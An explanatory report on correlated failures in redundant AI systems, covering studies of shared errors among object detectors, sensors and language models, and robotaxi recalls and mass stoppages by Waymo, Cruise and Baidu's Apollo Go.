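A car's perception software includes object detectors, neural networks that mark each vehicle or pedestrian in an image with a box and a label. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For every pair, they calculated the share of objects on which both detectors were wrong, counting false detections as well as misses. Voting cannot correct errors that both detectors make. The table gives three of the 21 pairs, and its second and third columns are calculated from the paper's results.

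| Pair of detectors | Average error of one | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 20% | about 4% | 15.6% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 23% | about 5% | 15.8% |
| FCOS and SSD | 20% | about 4% | 7.1% |

The two YOLO detectors share most of their errors, as expected for versions of the same design. Nagao and Machida conclude that errors overlap less between detectors with different architectures. This holds for most pairs, but SSD, which isn't a YOLO model, is in both the pair with the least overlap and the pair with the most. An engineer who chose a pair by design alone could easily have picked one whose errors overlap heavily.

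Adding more detectors reduced the share of errors common to all of them from 19.4% with one detector to 4.4% with five. Using one detector with images from five cameras, mounted 30 cm apart, lowered the share to 9.7%. These are best cases, because they assume the system always knows which output is right. Actual voting did worse. On a standard accuracy score where 1 is perfect, a majority vote among four detectors reached 0.609, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector. Voting among the five cameras lowered the score from 0.522 to below 0.4, because objects in the central camera's image were often displaced or partly hidden in the others.

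Detectors disagree so often that a car that slowed down at every disagreement would make little progress. With two detectors, exactly one was wrong on about 18% of the objects. With five, some were right and some wrong on about a third. The problem is worse if the second system is much weaker than the first. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) ran three open-source driving systems, Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, in simulation and recorded 23 missed objects, 17 of them in one of the three systems.

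### Cameras and lasers on real streets

A different sensor should help more than a different network, because it measures something else. Lidar, which many robotaxis carry, sends out laser pulses and measures distances from their reflections. It works in the dark but doesn't register colour. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on recordings of real streets and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each had found. The independent rate in the table is again calculated by multiplying the two miss rates.

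| Distance of the object | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distance explains part of the overlap, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But the overlap remains within every distance band, so other factors must also make objects hard for both sensors to detect. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar if they are mounted on the same car's roof.

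The miss rates apply to single moments and to research detectors with fixed settings. A robotaxi sees an object many times as it approaches, so it would miss far fewer. The differences between the columns are therefore more useful than the rates themselves. Which sensor finds an object that the others miss also depends on the type of object. The camera was the only sensor to find 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with 2.9% of trucks, whose large surfaces reflect plenty of laser light.

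### Correlated errors in large language models

The largest comparisons come from language models, because hundreds of them have answered the same public tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Sharing a base architecture raised the agreement by about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer raised it by about 7, so most of the agreement had other causes.

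More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies made them. This may be partly because they miss only the hardest questions. Some of the shared errors could also be mistakes in the answer key, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Either way, choosing more accurate models doesn't guarantee that their errors will be more varied.

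Two papers report similar overlaps. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

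Answering exam questions and making forecasts are very different from driving, so these percentages should not be applied to cars. The results still undermine the assumption that buying models from two companies is enough to get separate errors.

### Why an input that misleads one model often misleads others

Identical copies of a network respond to the same image in the same way because they have the same weights. Different networks have different weights, but their developers have usually trained them on similar photographs with similar labels. A network learns any pattern that helps to predict the label, including accidental ones. Bloomfield and colleagues encountered this when they tested a self-driving golf cart indoors, using a white panel with a picture of the back of a car. The cart's detector often classified the whole panel as a bed. They suspect that its training photographs had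 shown cars in other surroundings. Ordinary street photographs probably don't show cars on white panels either, so a second detector trained on them would have the same gap in its training data.

Attackers have exploited such similarities for more than a decade. They calculate small changes to an image that make their own network fail, then present the altered image to someone else's network. This works less reliably than against an identical copy, but often enough to be a known security problem. Kim and colleagues point to a possible explanation in research on language models, in which one model's internal representations could be translated into another's. Models that have learned similar features are likely to fail on similar inputs.

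In dense fog, a pedestrian 60 metres away may leave no trace in the camera's pixels, in which case a second network that receives the same pixels can't detect him either. A different architecture can only help with errors caused by the quirks of one network. Reducing errors caused by gaps in the training photographs requires training on different photographs, and detecting the pedestrian in fog requires another sensor. Neither of the two driving studies varied the training data separately, so they don't measure how much that would help.

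In all of these experiments, different programs or models failed together less often than identical copies would have. Where the results could be compared with independent failures, they failed together more often than independence predicts. For the three pairs of simulated detectors, adding the second detector gave about 30% to 80% of the reduction that independence would have given. An operator has to measure the figure for its own models by running both on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together, because it can't infer the figure from the architecture or the supplier's name. It has to repeat the count after each update to either model.

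### What a laboratory cannot show about rare conditions

Such a count is an average over the test images, most of which show ordinary conditions. Suppose that low sun through road spray makes both of a car's models fail, and that one image in 10,000 shows it. A random sample of 2,000 images, as many as Nagao and Machida took from each camera, would have an 82% chance of including none of these. The measured overlap would then leave out a condition in which a whole fleet might fail together. Larger datasets don't necessarily solve this problem. Cao and colleagues couldn't examine weather or lighting, because these vary by scene and no dataset records how they affect each object.

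Engineers can create rare scenes in a simulator, but the result depends on how realistic the simulator is. Bloomfield and colleagues tested their golf cart in a simulator as well as in the laboratory. Two problems appeared only with the real equipment. The detection rate for vehicles was low, and the lidar could miss obstacles in the camera's blind spot.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Better test images can't remove this limit. Knight and Leveson could reject independence because their programs failed often enough to be observed failing on the same inputs.

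If two models each fail once in 100,000 hours of driving and share 1% of their failures, 4,000 cars running both around the clock would have three or four joint failures a year, enough for the operator to notice. If the failures were independent, the first joint failure would take about 285 years on average. A year without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that joint failures happen less than once in about 12 million hours, a limit some 850 times the rate under independence. That year would amount to 35 million hours of driving, and few laboratories can run a test that long.

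## What recall records show about one fault repeated across a fleet

A carmaker that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and remedy it free of charge. On the standard form, called Part 573 after the regulation that requires it, the carmaker must state how many vehicles could have the defect and estimate what percentage do. For example, a carmaker that fitted some bolts from a bad batch might recall 50,000 cars and estimate that 2% have the defect, since only an inspection can show which cars have the bad bolts.

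Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and states that 100% of them have the defect. The company filed it because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and it knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Even if each citation went to a different car, more than 99% of the recalled cars had none. Waymo still attributed the defect to all of them because they all ran the software that contained it. A car that had never encountered a school bus could have made the same mistake at the first one.

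Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall involves no letters to owners or workshop visits. In the school-bus case, the company had updated every car 23 days before it filed the report. The chronology is still useful to outsiders because it shows how a repeated failure came to light and how long the correction took.

| Recall | Trigger | Incidents the company reported | Cars | From first reported event to remedy |
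|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, towed pickup | A pickup on tow, facing backwards at an angle | 2 | 444 | 32 days |
| Cruise, pullover after a crash | A pedestrian trapped under the car | 1 | 950 | About 5 weeks, with driverless service already halted |
| Waymo, school buses | A stopped bus that the car seems to be blocking | 12 citations | 3,067 | 56 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Deep water on a faster road | 1 | 3,791 | Restriction on the same day, no final remedy at the time of filing |
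| Waymo, freeway construction | Closed ramps and lanes | 13 | 3,871 | 79 days |

### One trigger that several cars meet

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and was angled across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted where the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck's driver did not stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. When Waymo announced the recall in February 2024, it said the software had made the error because the tow truck and the pickup faced different directions.

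If cars meet an odd object independently, two collisions with it within minutes are very unlikely, as the example of the polished milk tanker showed. In Phoenix the encounters were not independent, because the same pickup was travelling through an area full of Waymo cars. Once one Waymo car had hit the pickup, any other that approached it from a similar angle was likely to hit it too.

A road closure has the same effect but lasts for hours. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events on freeways. One car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the CBS News report *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said that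 his car sped up on a trip in May despite construction signs, lights and police ahead.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Thirteen events in 38 days average about one every three days, and if they had been independent, a day with five or more would occur about once in 90 years. The list is incomplete because Waymo also mentions "other events" without counting them, but a few more scattered cases would not change this clustering much. The same latent fault was repeated across the fleet, and a single evening's roadworks could trigger it in several cars. Those cars would also need help at about the same time, and the remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone.

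According to Waymo, the ADS may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. After the events in Phoenix, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. A month later, the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and looked for the root causes. The first version of the report, dated 17 June, describes the remedy only in general terms. According to the 2 July version, all driverless cars received new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one.

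On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a freeway in the city, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, noting that the new incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

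Eight days after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had no remedy for this when it filed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already finished the update for this second fault on 6 November.

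### School buses and the fault that came with an update

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side, is out. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but the problem began while they were waiting.

The ADS already had features that keep a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the ADS of a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. The older features had never caused this before the release. An engineer who tested only those features, or only the new prediction method, might have found nothing wrong.

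Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Nobody issued a citation. Waymo says its own field monitoring found this event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series.

In September, WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo car driving round a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it. Waymo had the earliest data, but its engineers identified the cause in October, after the broadcast, while analysing a rise in such events. The company does not give the day.

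On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. It reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The hotfix was meant to make the ADS prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of another vehicle's way.

On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. It complained that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required" (quoted in Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). An incident in early November does not prove this, because the car may not yet have had the hotfix. Two later incidents, on 12 and 14 January 2026,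 are stronger evidence because they happened about two months after the last car received the correction. They are among the incidents with Austin school buses that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet made a finding.

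The incidents therefore continued after the hotfix, but it is unclear how much it helped. About 8 weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and about 50 more before the query. Suppose 60% of the incidents came after the fix. If they were spread evenly over those 50 weeks, the weekly number fell by about three quarters. If they all happened by the end of March, it fell by just over a third. If 80% came after the fix, all by the end of March, the weekly number rose. The total number of incidents is hidden from the public, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing.

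The school district and Waymo also counted different things. The district counted every illegal pass, while Waymo's 12 citations are only those it traced to one mechanism, in which the car tries to get out of the way. A car might also pass a bus because it failed to detect a stop arm hidden by a tree or misread the flashing lights. Correcting one mechanism would leave any others in every car, where they could still endanger children crossing the road.

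### When the reduced behaviour is itself the defect

A shared fault can also be in the rules that tell a car what to do after something has gone wrong, as happened with a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard, but hit her as well and stopped on top of her. Its software then tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet towards the side of the road.

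Cruise reported in its recall filing that November that the collision detection software had misclassified the impact as one from the side, and that the ADS commanded the car to leave the traffic lane after certain collisions of that kind. That rule is sensible in many minor crashes because it clears the road and protects the passengers from a second impact, but it relies on the software having correctly determined what the car hit and where that person or object is now. All 950 recalled cars had the same rule and classifier, so every one of them had the fault, even though only a rare accident would expose it. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this type.

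In the same report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 to 100 million miles. A single car would not drive that far in its working life. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in late 2025, would cover that distance in 5 to 50 weeks.

The flood recall of 2026 concerns an earlier step in degraded operation. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car had perceived the hazard well enough, but it should have stopped. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded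 roads* (2026).

This recall covers both the fifth and the sixth generation of Waymo's ADS, which use different sets of sensors. An operator can't rely on that difference to keep both generations from failing in the same way if they follow the same rule after detecting the water.

Waymo restricted the whole fleet on the day of the accident. It changed the cars' maps and used weather-related controls to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It also suspended service in San Antonio (Transport Topics, 2026). The company was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

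The restriction does not seem to have been enough. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. CBS News named no cities, but Waymo's market in Georgia is Atlanta, so it is reasonable to conclude that cars there drove into water even though the restriction had applied to them since April. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the controls depended on official weather alerts and the water in Atlanta rose before an alert came. Waymo's report does not mention alerts or Atlanta, or describe what would switch the controls on. San Antonio is the only city for which the recall coverage directly confirms a pause, though that pause began in April.

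Both cases show that fallback rules are hard to test. Ordinary driving tests lane-keeping software on every trip, but the software for responding to a person under the car may run for the first time in a real accident.

### One correction for the whole fleet

An operator can correct all its cars at once, including the thousands that have not yet made the mistake. Waymo restricted 3,791 cars within a day of the flood in San Antonio, and its school-bus hotfix reached 3,067 cars in 12 days. Driving instructors and police officers correct drivers one at a time, and no safety campaign could change so many drivers' behavior so quickly. The software fix also stays in place, while drivers can slip back into old habits after a campaign ends.

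If this works as intended, a fleet should become safer with experience, and there is some evidence that Waymo's does. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) mentions an analysis of federal data that found the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as more of them came into service. The corrections may not have caused the falling rate, because the roads and hours of service have also changed. Still, it suggests that the average trip can get safer even as recalls accumulate.

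But sending out software is only part of the delay. In the school-bus case, 56 days passed from the first known event to the last car's update, and 38 of them were gone before the committee decided on the hotfix. The company needed those weeks to notice that the events were related, find the cause and write new code. With the towed pickup, the second collision came only a few minutes after the first. To protect the second car, someone at Waymo would have had to realize within those minutes that the tow truck was a danger to every other car nearby.

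The first correction was also incomplete in each of Waymo's three cases from 2025 and 2026. Cars passed school buses after the hotfix and apparently drove into floods after the restriction. On freeways, cars entered construction zones after the April mitigations and again after the new software in June. A correction that removes only one of several causes leaves the rest in every car, and the company may resume service believing the problem is fixed. Cruise's correction was never tested in this way, because General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and the corrected cars never returned to driverless passenger service.

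As a fleet grows, an incomplete correction does less to reduce the total number of incidents. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488. If each car drives as much as before, a correction must prevent about 32% of incidents per car to keep the total from rising over that period.

The school-bus fault also shows that software updates can spread mistakes as well as corrections. The cars did not have this fault before the release of 20 August, but most of the fleet had it by late September. Thousands of human drivers could not all pick up the same bad habit that quickly, though it may also be hard to teach them better ones.

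On balance, correcting a whole fleet at once makes sense for faults that the operator understands. For other faults, the fastest safe response in these records was to keep the cars away from the dangerous conditions, as Waymo did the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area roadworks. An operator can do this without knowing the cause, as long as it can recognise the conditions. That proved easier for freeways, where it could stop driving altogether, than for floods.

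### What recall reports leave out

A recall report gives the number of incidents but not how many times one could have happened. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations date from 25 September to 14 November 2025. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but miles are a poor measure of exposure because most of them involve no school bus. If the cars encountered a stopped bus 5,000 times in those seven weeks, about one encounter in 400 led to a citation, compared with one in 4,000 if there were 50,000 encounters. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the company included neither that rate nor its own in the report.

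Even the size of the fleet can be uncertain. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in October 2025, it estimated that 2,000 vehicles were involved. Two months later, Waymo recalled about 3,000.

Recall reports can also leave out incidents. The flood report describes one event, but 16 days earlier another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water elsewhere in San Antonio, and surveillance cameras in Austin recorded the company's cars driving into a flooded street and stalling, according to WSOC-TV. Waymo may have had reasons to treat these as different problems, since its recall concerns only faster roads. But an outsider relying on the recall report would conclude that the fault had appeared only once. Events that no one films, cites or reports, such as the car slowing to 5 mph on 22 September, appear only in the operator's own data.

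The form also has a field for the cause of the defect, which Waymo left empty in all three reports. Waymo still described the mechanism of the school-bus defect in some detail. For the construction zones, it gave two explanations joined by "and/or", so readers can't tell how many of the 13 cars failed to recognise the zone and how many recognised it but drove in anyway. Determining whether the November events had the same cause as those in May would require that breakdown.

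The number of recalls also does not measure how many faults a fleet shares. A company can correct a mistake in a routine update and file nothing if it does not consider the mistake a safety defect. Waymo sent out the school-bus hotfix more than a month before it filed a recall, and its engineers would have corrected the behaviour whatever the Safety Board had decided. An operator that files readily will therefore look worse than one that interprets the law narrowly, even if their cars are equally safe.

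Finally, the law concerns defects in vehicles, so if a power cut or network outage makes several hundred cars stop in the road as their engineers intended, a company can argue that none of them has a defect to report.

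## Case reports of many robotaxis stopping at once

The best-documented case of robotaxis blocking streets without a reported defect occurred during the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went out across a large area. Waymo published a short explanation within days and a fuller one on 30 January in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for carrying passengers in driverless cars (Waymo, 2026).

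### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. The company noticed the first dark traffic signals at about noon. Waymo says that for the next few hours its cars crossed junctions with dark signals and carried passengers without notable trouble. At about 3 pm it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities were losing power, but it kept offering rides.

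A Waymo car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction for the answer. The answer usually comes quickly, but from about 5 pm the cars sent far more requests than normal, the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions with dead lights until somebody replied. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It then directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Rides resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

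Waymo has not explained in detail why the requests rose at 5 pm and not at noon. The sun set a few minutes before 5 pm that day, and the darkness may have lowered the software's confidence in what it detected at junctions with unlit signals. More of them may also have lost power by then, and more people may have wanted a ride on the last Saturday before Christmas. The company has not published the number of requests or how long its agents took to answer them.

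The confirmation rule dated from before Waymo had a large fleet. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. If about 70 agents were on duty in December, as in February 2026, and all had worked only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars to look after. But they were also answering cars in other cities.

Waymo could have stopped the service sooner. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, told city politicians that the company's protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips under way. It suspended the service around the time it became clear that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

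### What the emergency services encountered

A committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo and several city departments on 2 March 2026. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the Department of Emergency Management, said her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted Waymo's executives instead of the hotline and reached them almost at once.

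Firefighters rely on that hotline when a stuck robotaxi is in their way. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests that had slowed its remote assistance. The two are nominally separate ways to get a car moving again, but the blackout overloaded both at the same time.

SFCTA also reported at least 63 manual retrievals, in which someone had to go to the car and drive or tow it away. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

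Accounts differ on how many of the stalled cars city crews had to move. Carroll said that crews moved many of them and had become "a default roadside assistance". Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand, and SFCTA reports "at least two". Crews may have moved others without Waymo knowing, or Carroll may have used "many" loosely.

Carroll also said the trouble with the robotaxis began almost immediately, as the city "went dark", while Waymo says it began at about 5 pm. If she meant nightfall, the accounts agree. But one car blocked crews on their way to the original fire, probably early in the afternoon, well before the surge in requests. SFCTA gives no time for that incident, so Waymo's cars may have had more trouble that afternoon than the company believes.

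### Stoppage events

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm, the most quoted figure from that day. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, for instance from a remote agent. More than 96% of the events ended with the car driving on by itself, and the rest ended with a manual retrieval. This is consistent with SFCTA's count of 63 retrievals, which is 3.95% of the total.

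Some reports have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. SFCTA itself wrote of "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled", which can't be right because only 829 were in the area. Each car stopped for two minutes or longer about 1.9 times on average, though some may have stopped five times and others never.

Not all the stops involved dark signals. Waymo pointed out that the total may include cars that stopped because of other drivers' erratic behaviour, a congested merge or a stopped vehicle ahead. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo also repeated an objection from 2024, when the CPUC was adopting the definition, that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received.

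Waymo goes too far in concluding from this that the total does not indicate how its cars affected traffic. A robotaxi that waits two minutes behind another stationary robotaxi still fills a lane, and a car that blocks a junction for 110 seconds is not counted. The true number of obstructions could be higher or lower than 1,593.

The total would be much more useful with the figure for an ordinary Saturday, without which nobody outside the company can say how many of the stops the blackout added. Waymo at first refused to release even the December total, and it still claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

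The other is how long the stops lasted. If all 1,593 happened between 5 pm and 11 pm and lasted 3 minutes on average, about 13 cars were standing still at any moment. If they lasted 20 minutes on average, about 89 were. Waymo gave no durations in its filing, and at the hearing its representatives declined to tell the supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

The company's claim that its cars handled most dark signals well holds up under a rough check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage event had happened at one, there would have been about one event for every four or five crossings, so at least three-quarters of the crossings involved no stop of that length. With hundreds of cars on the road, the stops that did occur were enough to jam junctions. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars had crowded the crossing outside his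 flat.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan, a city in central China, has the country's largest deployment of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of these cars stopped in the road and stayed there. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) summarises a statement that Wuhan's traffic police issued early the next morning. The police said their hotline had received reports of immobilised cars from about 8:57 pm, and that a preliminary investigation suggested a system failure. They also said that all passengers had left the cars safely, nobody was injured, and the exact cause was still under investigation.

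The usual figure of about 100 cars is less well supported. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* attributed "more than 100" to the police statement. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributed "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. The officer is the more likely source, since Zhang's summary of the police statement mentions only "multiple" cars. A later Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

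Most of the fleet probably did not stop in traffic. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars. If so, about one in ten is known to have stopped. The Los Angeles Times reports a fleet of only hundreds, which would make the share larger. The rest of the cars may have been parked or charging, or the fault may have affected only some of the fleet. Nobody has published the number of cars that kept driving, although it would help a lot in identifying the cause.

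Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports several rear-end collisions. Passengers could open the doors, but many were afraid to get out on an elevated ring road with traffic on both sides. The longest wait was nearly two hours. Police and Apollo Go staff went from car to car to fetch passengers and tow the vehicles, and had reached all the passengers by the early hours of 1 April.

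The help available inside the cars worked for some passengers but not for others. One passenger saw a message on the screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Ten minutes later he pressed the SOS button, and an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and told him he could leave. Other passengers found that the button did nothing or that the system ended the call. One needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

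### What is known about the cause in Wuhan

The only official diagnosis is "system failure". The most widely repeated explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a fallback rule that made them stop where they were. 数智研究社 states this as fact but gives no official source for it. TechNode reported it only as a suggestion by industry analysts, who also considered weaknesses in the system's algorithms.

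*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reported the view of Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. He thought a communication breakdown between the cars and the back end, the operator's central computers, was more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars had stopped at the same time. This fits the arithmetic of repeated failures in the earlier example of the polished milk tanker, since a hundred cars on different streets would be very unlikely to misread a hundred different scenes within the same fifteen minutes.

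Passengers' experiences mostly support him. Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. About half an hour later, he heard an automated message that gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system had responded, so it could evidently still move once it received help.

The same details are evidence against a general failure of the mobile network. At least one passenger reached an agent through the car within seconds, and Lu's app still showed his trip as active. A fault in Baidu's servers, or in the software that manages the connection to them, would explain this better. It is also possible that the SOS button uses a separate channel. A faulty update to part of the fleet that evening would look much the same from the outside, and nothing published so far rules it out.

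On 2 April, an official of Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the findings. Five months later, neither the cause nor the details of Baidu's corrections had been published, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no official explanation seems to have been given since. FintecDaily itself refers to a cloud failure, which suggests that the Chinese press has largely accepted this unconfirmed explanation.

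### The licence freeze and the return to Wuhan

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Some early reports that it was already resuming were wrong. Later that month, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars. As a result, no robotaxi company in the country could enlarge its fleet, start new tests or enter new cities, even if its own cars had not stopped (Gioino, 2026, *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*). The regulators also ordered a safety review of the whole industry.

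The disruption also affected Baidu's service in other cities. By late June, service was back to normal in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou, but Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou, Jiaxing and some other cities still had none, according to 王 (2026) in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*. In Wuhan, residents found rows of the cars under sunshades in a remote car park. The app still listed the city as open, but displayed a message that no car was free when anyone tried to order a ride.

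Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) said that the review ended in late June and that some cities began issuing permits again in July. Wuhan residents had filmed Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with a safety driver. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that passengers could order rides in three districts, the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. FintecDaily described this as a limited trial on the edge of the city, away from the busiest roads. Passengers in Caidian could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

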